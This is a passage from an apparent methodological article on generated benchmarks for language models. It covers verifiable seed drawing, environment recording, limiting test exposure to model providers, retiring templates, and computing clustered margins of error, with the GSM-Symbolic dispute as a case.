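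Publishing several hashes and later revealing only one has the same effect. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) calculates the advantage for a related problem, in which the owner of a private dataset must show auditors a random sample. If a benchmark has 1,000 private items, ten of them faulty, a random sample of 100 misses all ten with probability 0.35. If the owner secretly draws five samples and shows only the best, the probability rises to 0.88.

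To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the owner register a commitment to the whole dataset with several independent servers, under a name agreed in advance. Each server accepts only one commitment per name, and auditors require confirmation from all of them, so one honest server is enough to block a second attempt. A public random number generated after registration then determines the sample. The number comes from drand, a network whose members jointly publish a new one every three seconds. Auditors also check which commitment the servers hold, so the owner can't discard an unfavorable draw and claim a technical fault. An owner who can freely change names or identities could still try again, so the auditors must keep these fixed too.

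The same principle applies to the seed of a generated test. The evaluator draws a secret number S, publishes its hash and announces which future public random number, R, will complete the seed. Once R appears, the hash of S and R together becomes the master seed. The evaluator can't control the seed because R is unpredictable, and outsiders can't compute it because S is secret. Karamuk and colleagues credit NIST, the US standards agency, with describing this construction for random sampling.

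Combining the two numbers also helps date the seed. The published hash proves that S existed by the time the hash was published. R proves that the finished seed did not exist before R was generated, which a hash alone can't prove.

An evaluator who keeps a whole task type secret can include its code in the committed file, but needs a new task type after revealing the code. Showing auditors a random sample of items instead only partly solves this, because each item reveals its template. If 1,000 items come equally from 20 hidden templates, a random sample of 100 will include all 20 templates about nine times out of ten.

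For language models, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar procedure of committing first and revealing later, with a blockchain as the public record. For a single seed, a dated archive outside the evaluator's control would serve the same purpose if readers trust it.

### Drawing the seed after training ends

Drawing the seed after a model's training ends prevents the model from training on the test through a leaked seed. The organisers of SMT-COMP, the solver competition whose scrambling Weber analysed, similarly draw the seed after the entrants' final deadline. They use it both to select problems from a public library and to scramble them.

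Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) set out the rule for calculating the seed in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*. Entrants submit a whole number with each solver. The organisers add up these numbers, leaving out those for their own solvers, and take the remainder after dividing by 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion). They multiply the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index by 100, drop any fraction and add the result to the remainder. Winterer and colleagues say this guarantees that the organisers can't manipulate the seed for or against a particular solver.

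The SMT-COMP *Participants* page for 2007 gives a worked example of the first part. Seven outside entries came with numbers ranging from 1 to 1,548,658,345, and the total of 1,674,572,519 gave a seed of 600,830,695. If the competition had relied on this sum alone, an entrant who saw all the other numbers before submitting could have chosen the seed. The index prevents this as long as nobody knows its opening value when entries close.

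In 2026, entries closed when 10 June ended in the last time zone on Earth, an hour and a half before the exchange opened on 11 June. The rules allow the competition to start at any time after that opening, but they take the index value from the first trading day on or after "the date specified in the timeline", and the timeline has no such date. *20th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2025)* (Bobot, Déharbe and colleagues, 2025) did give a date, setting 27 June as the deadline for final solvers and 30 June as the day for the index. Without a fixed date, organisers could in principle wait for a value they liked, so anyone who copies the method should name the exact day in advance.

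A stock index is also more predictable than a random number. If it stands at 20,000 and will almost certainly open within 1% of that, it has only about 40,000 plausible opening values. At 10,000 items a second, a developer who knew the rest of the seed could generate all 40,000 possible 1,000-item tests in just over an hour and train on them before the deadline. The drand network avoids this problem because its numbers have 256 bits.

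SMT-COMP can draw its seed late because entrants submit finished programs by a deadline. Language-model developers release models throughout the year, and evaluators can't make them wait. But an evaluator can set a date for each round of testing. They could, for example, draw a seed on the first day of each quarter and test only the models available by then. Models released later would be tested in the next round. *Sophon*'s developers already plan to retest leading models every quarter, but on the same published seeds.

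Drawing the seed after the model is fixed works best with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The evaluator can record a hash of the model's files before drawing the seed, and later show that the tested model is the same one. For a model that runs on the provider's computers, the evaluator usually has only the provider's word that the version behind a given name hasn't changed.

*Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024) reports a test of Gemini 1.5 Flash 002, a Google model, on a variant of an AtCoder contest. The contest took place on 10 November 2024, after the model's release, which is the right order. Contestants knew how the program would generate the test inputs, but not the inputs themselves. The problem was also new. This gave the test an advantage over one that only uses a new seed, because a developer can practise on a public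 generator for months before the evaluator draws the seed.

Language-model tests also need some secrecy after the draw. SMT-COMP bars its solvers from communicating with other machines, so a seed that everyone can work out does no harm. But an AI agent with internet access could install a public generator during the test, enter the seed and read off the answers. Combining the public number with a secret S prevents this until the evaluator retires the items.

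Changing the seed every quarter makes scores from different rounds less comparable, because one sample of items may be harder than another. The evaluator can retest older models on the new items, but only while providers still offer those models. Scores are easier to compare when the test is large, because the average difficulty varies less between samples.

Researchers can also strengthen a study by archiving its plan before generating the seed. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) tested how 60 small language-model systems combine arithmetic operations. Before generating the seed for the tasks, Marincat deposited the protocol, the code and the rules for judging success, with copies in Software Heritage, an independent archive of source code. This made later changes to those files detectable, but it did not guarantee that the study would follow the plan. The software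 evaluated each system as it finished, although the plan was to wait for all 60, and Marincat corrected an error in the counting of test cases after seeing results. Marincat disclosed both, and readers can use the archived files to compare the plan with what happened.

### Recording the exact version

A revealed seed is useful only to people who have the exact version of the code that used it. Each random choice uses up part of a fixed sequence of numbers, so adding one choice to the code can change all the later ones.

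Items can also change for reasons outside the generator's code. *MELD* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out research, reports that identical seeds gave different neural networks under different versions of jax and flax, two machine-learning libraries. The researchers therefore remeasured the baseline scores with their own versions. Python can also order a set of words differently from one run to the next, so a generator that picks names from such a set may give different items even on the same computer.

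The organisers of the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, another contest for solvers, recorded what others need to repeat their random selection of problems. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* page gives the seed, the operating system (Fedora 41) and the version of its C library (glibc 2.40-26). An archive holds the source code, the lists of available problems and the organisers' selection, so anyone can rerun the program and compare the result. Anyone could have guessed the seed, 2026, so this record makes the selection reproducible but doesn't keep it secret.

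The most reliable method for a generated benchmark is to save the whole software environment, with every library at a fixed version, and include its hash in the committed file. The evaluator should also include a hash of the generated test. If someone reruns the generator and gets a different test, that hash will show whether the new output or the evaluator's saved copy is the original.

Saving the test is essential when a language model writes part of it, as with the MuSR murder mysteries. The seed may reproduce the logic of each story, but the wording depends on a model that its provider may change or withdraw. *PowerBench* has the same problem if a separate model rewords its questions.

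Committing to one version of the generator means keeping its errors too. *Sophon*'s developers give each release of the generator a version number and promise to keep old releases available, so they can correct errors while keeping earlier results reproducible. An evaluator who finds an error in the middle of a test should likewise leave the committed version unchanged. They can publish a list of the affected items, report the score with and without them, and correct the code before drawing the next seed.

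## Testing models without giving the private items away

A private seed keeps test items secret only until the evaluator tests a hosted model, because the provider then receives the questions. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of benchmarking papers which found that 42% of them may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. The researchers behind those papers had sent 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to services whose terms did not rule out training on users' data. These figures do not measure how much of that data OpenAI used for training.

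Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare the problem with that of the SAT, the American college admissions test. SAT questions can stay fairly safe because test-takers have limited memories, whereas a model provider can log every question word for word.

Evaluators can run open-weight models on their own computers, so the questions don't reach the model's developer. Other leaks are easier to overlook. If a second company's language model marks the answers, that company receives the questions too. Generated tests avoid this because code marks the answers. A model with web access may also paste a question into a search engine, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, does not enable web search in its tests.

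Truong and colleagues place benchmarks on a range from public to private. Stanford's HELM publishes almost everything, including its prompts and the models' responses. At the other end, the data company Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards secret and blocks models that may have seen them. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They also suggest generating questions from templates during testing, so that "each model encounter is novel", although the templates themselves would be reused.

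Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) make this distinction in *Benchmark Contamination* by sorting contamination into five types, according to the safeguard each defeats. Keeping a test private stops only the first type, in which the item itself gets into the training data. A new item from a familiar template is still vulnerable to what they call distributional contamination.

### An exposure budget

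A generator makes it easy to use each item once and discard it. But the model's provider can learn the templates from a sample of items and rebuild the generator, as Liu and colleagues did for 33 tasks.

Suppose that a benchmark has 30 private templates, each about as simple as the apples question. In each round of testing, the evaluator sends 200 new items, drawn at random from the templates, to each of ten providers. One round discloses the following:

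| | To one provider | To all ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 | 2,000 |
| Average items per template | 6.7 | 67 |
| Chance that every template appears at least once | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Names seen from a template's list of 20 | 6 | 19 |
| Share of the next round's texts already seen | 0.004% | 0.04% |

The disclosed items hardly matter, since almost none will come up again. Exposing the templates matters more, because each provider has probably seen them all after one round. A programmer can write a new generator for the apples question from two or three examples, even with most of the names missing. Training directly on the disclosed items would be slower. Spiesberger and colleagues used 125 murder mysteries to raise Olmo's score, and collecting that many items from one template would take 19 rounds at 6.7 items per round.

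Budgeting templates therefore makes more sense than budgeting items. Suppose the evaluator treats a template as known once a provider has received 20 items from it, which is a generous limit. Spreading 200 items over all 30 templates uses up the stock in three rounds. If the evaluator instead uses ten different templates in each round, with 20 items from each, the stock also lasts three rounds and each provider still receives 600 items, but the templates are new to every provider in all three rounds, not just the first. However, each score then depends more on which ten templates the evaluator picked, and scores from different rounds are harder to compare.

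The combined column matters if items spread beyond the company that received them, for example if someone posts them online. If each provider had a 5% chance of leaking its items in a given round, there would be a 40% chance of at least one leak among the ten.

Evaluators can disclose fewer private items by reusing them within a round. If they test one provider's model at several reasoning levels, they can send the same 200 questions each time without disclosing anything new.

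The methods for limiting exposure differ in what they hide and whom the evaluator has to trust:

| Method | What the provider receives | Who must be trusted | Value for generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The questions | The provider | Protects templates if the provider keeps to it |
| Third party runs the test | Only the results | The third party | Protects items and templates |
| Protected hardware | Only the results | The hardware maker, the cloud company and the software | Protects items and templates |
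| Joint encrypted computation | Only the results | Both sides to follow the protocol | The same protection, but very slow |
| Proofs of correct answers | The questions | The provider, about how it found the answers | Suits some generated puzzles but exposes templates |
| Hashed answers | The questions | The evaluator, to have the right answers | Very little |
| Randomised answer key | The questions | The evaluator, to keep the random choices secret | Useful if a generated test stays in use |
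| Test used for one period | The questions | The provider, until the period ends | Made for generated items |
| Sealed exam | The questions, once its model is frozen | The organisers, and the provider not to change the model | Protects templates that are used only once |

### Contracts

An evaluator can ask the provider to agree not to store the prompts or train on them. This is the easiest method and needs no change to the model or the test, but the evaluator usually can't check whether the provider complies.

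The ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires such agreements from every provider whose model the foundation tests. The foundation still calls the tasks it sends to providers "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version of the benchmark has 120 of these tasks and another 120 that are fully private. The foundation releases a new version roughly once a year. It also treats a narrowing gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks as a possible sign of leakage. A narrower gap could also mean that models have become better at unfamiliar tasks.

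Providers can change their terms. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep all prompts and responses for 30 days to guard against misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the rule overrode existing agreements not to retain data, including for customers who used the model through other companies' platforms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have meant handing over its private tasks.

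Anthropic later offered an alternative to the rule. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes a system that gives customers the same privacy as zero retention, and Anthropic now notifies some organisations that they are eligible. An evaluator who has promised to keep a test secret may be unable to let a company train on the prompts, or even keep them for 30 days to detect misuse.

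People make the foundation's tasks, so replacing each one takes human work. An evaluator with a generator could have tested Fable 5 without giving away any private items, by using new items from published templates and withholding only the private templates.

### Running the model where neither side can look

A third party can run the test if the model's owner and the evaluator both trust it with their secrets. TRUCE, a system by Rajore and colleagues, supports this arrangement and four others: the owner runs the model, the evaluator runs it, or the two use protected hardware or a cryptographic protocol.

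Protected hardware creates an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside it and signs the hash. The model's owner and the evaluator each check this hash against the software they agreed on. If it matches, they send in the model and the questions, both encrypted. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the result, so even the company that owns the computer shouldn't be able to read the questions.

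The cryptographic alternative, secure multi-party computation, has the two sides exchange scrambled data and work out the model's responses together, without either seeing the other's secret. Both must know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions assume that neither side deviates from the protocol. Rajore and colleagues measured the cost for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, using samples of 100 tokens:

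| Method | Seconds per sample | Data sent for 5,153 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 | 26 GB |
| Protected hardware | 0.0535 | 26 GB |
| Secure multi-party computation | 12.3 | 199,000 GB |

At these rates, the cryptographic method would need about 41 minutes and 7,700 GB of traffic for 200 short items. Current models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so it is hard to see how the method could work for them yet. Protected hardware added only 1% to the running time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a 4% to 8% loss of speed on the same type of graphics processor, NVIDIA's H100.

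Older protected hardware without a graphics processor is much more expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in an Amazon enclave at 1.84 tokens a second. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor. (Their introduction puts the factor at 21.7, but that is the ratio for an unprotected CPU.) Their design also publishes a signed record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, so outsiders can check which test produced a score without seeing the test.

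*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first full trial with two organisations' real secrets. In 2026, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. AVERI, an independent evaluation group, encrypted the questions, decrypted the responses and scored them. An earlier pilot with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of data.

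In principle, the provider's code could copy the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google could not meet this condition because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI had to accept code it couldn't fully inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud computer and verified the enclave's signed report. The trial improved on sending questions through an ordinary connection, but AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

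A generated benchmark could gain more from an enclave than a fixed benchmark could. The evaluator could run the generator inside the enclave, draw the seed there and release only the overall score. The provider would then see neither the items nor the templates, so the evaluator could reuse the same templates for many rounds.

### Publishing questions and hiding answers

Other methods verify a model's outputs but don't hide the test questions from its provider, who still reads every prompt. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues use such proofs to let a developer show that a model gave particular outputs without revealing how the model works. *NanoZK* (2026) offers a similar guarantee to people who use a hosted model.

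*P4Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, uses the proofs to hide answers. It publishes the problems, and the provider submits a proof that its answers are correct. Anyone can check the proof without learning the answers. The tasks are SAT puzzles and discrete logarithms. To solve a discrete logarithm, the model must find the power to which a given number was raised, when only the remainder after division is known. Both kinds of problem are easy to generate and quick to check, so the method suits benchmarks that generate their own questions.

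The method's full title overstates its protection by calling it "contamination-proof". A provider can solve the published problems with ordinary software and train its model on the solutions, or train it on other problems of the same kind. A proof that an answer is correct also does not show that the language model found it.

Another approach, called hashmarking, is to publish each question with a hash of its answer. A developer hashes the model's answer the same way and checks whether the two match. The hash function is slow, to stop people from trying every possible answer, and its input includes the question's text so that nobody can prepare a table of hashes in advance. The method was designed for dangerous subjects, where publishing an answer key would be harmful, and it needs answers that are hard to guess but have only one correct form.

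Hashing an answer achieves little when a short program can compute it, so generated questions rarely benefit from hashing. The apples question has only 179 possible answers, from 20 to 198. At one hash a minute, an attacker could try them all in three hours, but adding the two numbers would be faster.

*CapBencher* hides the answer key by making it partly random. Each question has several correct answers, and the evaluator publishes only one, chosen at random. For example, the apples question could ask for either the total or the total plus one. A model that has never seen the key can match it only half the time on average, however good it is at arithmetic. On 1,000 such questions the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 55% would be strong evidence that the model had learned the key.

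This alarm is useful when a generated test is used for a long time, but the random choices must not come from a public seed. It also can't detect same-generator training. A model that has practised on a million other apple questions still can't know which answer the evaluator picked, so it too would score about 50%.

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose publishing each question only as the internal numbers a model produces when it reads the question. That model could answer from these numbers, but developers would not have the text that ordinary training requires. Other models would need the numbers translated, and the evaluator would need access to those models' internals, which hosted services rarely give. The proposal is meant for fixed sets of questions. With a public generator, someone could run all 162,000 apple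 questions through the original model and see which ones produce the published numbers.

### Tests that expire

Evaluators can plan for disclosure if it is hard to prevent. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make a new private test every six months from recent research articles. A program generates the items, which require the model to put shuffled sentences back in order, restore missing sentences, or choose the passage that comes next. After testing the models, the researchers publish the items and mark them as expired.

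They compare this with the one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable if each key is random and used only once. The comparison is loose because an expired test, unlike a used key, reveals the form of the next one. The code is also public, so a developer can make unlimited practice questions from other articles. The articles used in the test are public too, and a model trained after they appeared may know the original order of the sentences. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination, because the model has seen the source of the item but not the item itself.

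Liang and colleagues generated one test 32 times from the same articles, using a different seed each time to change the items. Llama 3 8B's scores varied by about 2.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation below 1, so the choice of seed made little difference to that model's results.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes keeping even the types of task secret until the test. Developers would know only the rules, such as the length limits and how scoring works. They would submit their models before the organisers opened the tasks. The organisers would then run every model through the same software, and afterwards publish the tasks, scoring code and software. A hash published beforehand would let outsiders check that nobody had changed the tasks.

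Testing a hosted model would still reveal the questions to its provider, but by then the models would be fixed and the questions about to become public. The organisers couldn't confirm that a provider hadn't changed its model, so Cruz and Aji would list results for hosted models separately and mark them as less certain. Task authors could submit generators, which would produce as many items as each task needs. The main burden is that people must invent new task types for every exam. Nobody had run such an exam when Cruz and Aji proposed it, and they acknowledge that a handful of tasks might not represent a model's abilities well.

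### What repeated scoring gives away

A developer can learn the answers to a hidden test from scores alone. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and developers may submit programs as often as they like. One developer submits a program that gives arbitrary answers, then changes one answer at a time and resubmits. The score rises by half a percentage point if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if it is wrong. After at most 201 submissions, the developer has the whole answer key without reading a question.

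Most developers would not do this deliberately, but choosing between versions of a model by their test scores has a similar, milder effect. Organisers can limit it by rounding the scores, restricting the number of submissions or keeping a second test for the end. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2025) describes a contest that used semi-private tasks for a live leaderboard and scored entries on private tasks only once, at the end. The foundation also tells providers that its tests are not a development tool.

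With a generator, the evaluator can draw new items for every submission, so the answer-key attack fails. Truong and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that some randomness of this kind reduces the incentive to tailor a model to a test.

Even with fresh items, a developer can submit many versions and report the luckiest. Cruz and Aji cite a study which found that providers had tested up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on responses, before releasing one. Choosing the best result inflates the score, as picking the best of many seeds does. If 27 equally good versions would each get 66% right in the long run, and each is tested on its own 200 items, the best score will be almost 7 points too high on average. The remedy is to test the chosen version again on new items and publish only that result.

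A second test on new items removes the luck but not the adaptation to the templates. If one version is better at the 30 hidden templates, it will keep its advantage on every fresh sample, even if it is no better at anything else. A developer who picks that version has fitted the model to the generator by selection instead of training. Separate scores for each template make this easier, since they show which changes helped with which kind of question. An enclave doesn't prevent this if the developer keeps receiving scores.

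### When to retire items and templates

An evaluator should set the rules for retirement before the first test, because it is tempting to keep an expensive template in use. For a benchmark like the one with 30 templates, reasonable rules would be:

1. Retire each item at the end of the round in which any provider receives it. Until then, reuse it only for models in that round.
2. Set a limit for each template on the number of items sent to any one provider and on the number of scored submissions. Retire the template when it reaches either limit.
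3. Retire a template immediately if its items or a close copy of its code appear in public, or if a provider breaks its agreement. If only the items from one seed leak and the template is already public, a new seed is enough.
4. Stop using a whole task type as a held-out family once its templates have been exposed.
5. Publish the retired items, code and seed after the round's scores are final, so that outsiders can look for errors. Keep using the published templates for practice and for comparisons with older results, but report those scores separately.
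6. Write replacements before they are needed. At ten templates per round and four rounds a year, the benchmark needs 40 new templates annually.

To apply these rules, the evaluator needs a log of which items went to which provider, on what date and under what terms. The evaluator should also record whether the model had web access, because an agent can look up a leaked answer during the test. Angulo and colleagues point out that this kind of contamination happens during a particular run, so a benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance. Their reporting form allows "unknown" as an entry, which evaluators will often need because they can't tell whether a provider kept the questions.

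The sixth rule will probably be the hardest to keep. An evaluator who can write only ten good templates a year has enough for one round of private testing at this rate, and should use public templates for the rest of its testing.

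## Computing a score and its margin of error from generated items

An evaluator can generate 10,000 items from ten good templates. If a model's true accuracy is p and it answers n independent items, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the score falls within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time. At 80% accuracy and 10,000 independent items, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points.

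But items from the same template aren't independent. A model that can add two-digit numbers will solve nearly all apples questions, and one that reads "buys" as "loses" will fail nearly all of them. Each apples question after the first few adds very little information.

### The design effect

The correlation within templates, r, measures how strongly a template's items tend to be right or wrong together. It is the variance of the model's success rates across templates, divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if every template is equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model solves every item from some templates and none from the rest. A model that always solves 67 of 100 templates, never solves 7, and gets the other 26 right half the time has an accuracy of 80% and an r of about 0.6.

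Let v = p(1 − p) be the variance of one item's score, which is 1 or 0. The total score on m independent items would have a variance of mv. Items from one template also contribute a covariance of rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance is mv + m(m − 1)rv. Dividing this by mv gives the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r.

The number of items divided by the design effect is the effective number of items, meaning how many independent items would give the same precision. With 100 templates, 50 items from each and r = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.6 = 30.4. The 5,000 items therefore count as about 164. At 80% accuracy the standard error is 3.1 points, whereas the simple formula gives 0.6. Here are some other designs with the same r and accuracy:

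| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Effective number | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 156 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 164 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 166 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 781 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,471 | 1.0 |

The effective number of items can't exceed the number of templates divided by r, however many seeds the evaluator uses. For 100 templates, that limit is 167. Writing 400 more templates reduces the error far more than generating any number of extra items from the existing 100.

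Limiting a test to fewer templates to preserve secrecy therefore increases its margin of error. For the 200-item tests in the exposure budget described earlier, the standard error at 80% accuracy and r = 0.6 would be 10 points with ten private templates and about 6 with all 30.

An r of 0.6 is plausible for word problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 open models on GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 items from each of 100 templates. The items form 50 sets, each with one item per template. Because every set has the same templates, scores differ between sets only through variation within templates, and their variance is v(1 − r)/100. If the paper's ± figures are standard deviations over the 50 sets, r was between 0.2 and 0.7, with a median of about 0.5.

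### What the score is supposed to predict

The right margin of error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from its performance on the wider set of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

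With a generator, "similar questions" could mean new items from the same templates or items from new templates. In the example with 5,000 items, the standard error is 0.4 points for new items from the same 100 templates, and extra seeds would reduce it further. The standard error for new templates of the same kind is 3.1 points. A company that needs software for one type of scheduling problem can use the smaller figure, but anyone who presents the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning needs the larger one. Even the larger figure is valid only if the templates are a random sample of the problems of interest, and benchmark builders usually choose templates that are convenient to write.

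The correlation can also differ between tasks with the same average score. NIST gives an example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One task is about tables of data, and the other is about whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more from question to question. If a generator's templates differed in this way, the task with more variation between templates would need more templates.

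### Calculating the error from results

If every template has the same number of items, the evaluator can calculate the standard error by taking the standard deviation of the model's scores on each template and dividing it by the square root of the number of templates. This needs no separate estimate of r.

For groups of unequal size, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a clustered standard error:

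√(SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j from the same group. If items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the error grows.

Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies an r of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. Standard errors that are too small seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

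Alternatively, the evaluator can repeatedly draw a random sample of whole templates, with replacement, and recalculate the score each time. The spread of these scores estimates the standard error. Resampling individual items would wrongly treat items from the same template as independent. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons, and notes that all its methods are decades old.

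Neither method works well with very few templates. With five, the 95% interval should extend 2.8 standard errors either way instead of 2, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. A single template gives no estimate of the variation between templates.

A model may also give different answers to the same item. Asking again averages out this randomness, but asking a new item from the same template does this and also averages over the numbers in the question. Repeated answers are therefore mainly useful when items are scarce or private. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, setting it to zero triples the variance between questions, because a question the model would have answered correctly 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right.

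### GSM-Symbolic and the claim that models don't reason

A well-known dispute over a generated test was largely about these calculations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 randomly chosen GSM8K test questions, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them.

Most models did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9b-it, for example, scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the variants, although GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, and Gemma2-9B's best and worst differed by more than 12 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into training data. They also made versions with extra steps, and one called GSM-NoOp with irrelevant remarks, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Scores on GSM-NoOp fell by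 up to about 65 points. From all these results, they hypothesised that the models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that the variation between sets was unsurprising. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each item, its scores on sets of 100 items have a standard deviation of 4 points, so a gap of 12 points between the best and worst of 50 sets is to be expected. They also found a significant difference between scores on the originals and variants for only four of the 25 models, and one of those, Llama3-8b, did better on the variants.

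Two of those four differences may not be real. In the 2024 results, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have exactly the same variant scores and standard deviations as their Instruct versions, which looks like a copying error. When Długosz and colleagues reran them, Gemma-7b scored 48% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, compared with 50% and 25.6% in the 2024 results. Llama3-8b scored lower on the variants than on the originals, whereas in the 2024 results it had scored higher.

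In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defended the result with a t-test comparing the 50 variant scores with the score on the original questions. The drops were significant for most of the models they examined. But the test assumes the original score is exact, although it comes from one answer to each of 100 questions. With a standard deviation of 3 points between sets, the average of 50 sets has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so a drop of 1 point would count as significant. An original set that happened to have slightly easier numbers could produce such a drop.

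Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, a model should solve either all variants of a question or none, depending on whether it truly understands the question, so r should be 1. This is a fair standard for consistency, and the models clearly fell short of it. However, a model can fail a variant through an arithmetic slip, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that it can't reason.

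### The re-evaluation

To account for the templates, Długosz and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each model's probability of answering correctly, with one term for the difficulty of each template and another for whether the item was an original or a variant. They repeated the fit on 2,000 random selections of templates. The formula compares each original with its own variants, which is more precise than treating them as unrelated. At 80% accuracy and r = 0.6, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points instead of 4. Unlimited variants would reduce it only to 2.5, because there are still only 100 originals.

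Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, but the drop was significant at the usual 5% level for only eight:

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | p-value | Corrected for 20 tests | Allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| Gemma2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.013 |
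| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.207 |
| Llama3-8b | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7b | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.133 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model were equally good at both kinds of question. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average even if no model has a real drop. Długosz and colleagues therefore also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. Only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

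This doesn't prove that the other 19 models had no drop. Eight significant results are more than chance would usually produce, and nearly all the differences are in the same direction. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, and many belong to the same families, so their results aren't independent. Ivanova and colleagues tried to allow for this by picking one model from each of seven families. The overall drop was significant when they picked the largest models (p = 0.047) but not when they picked the smallest (p = 0.078).

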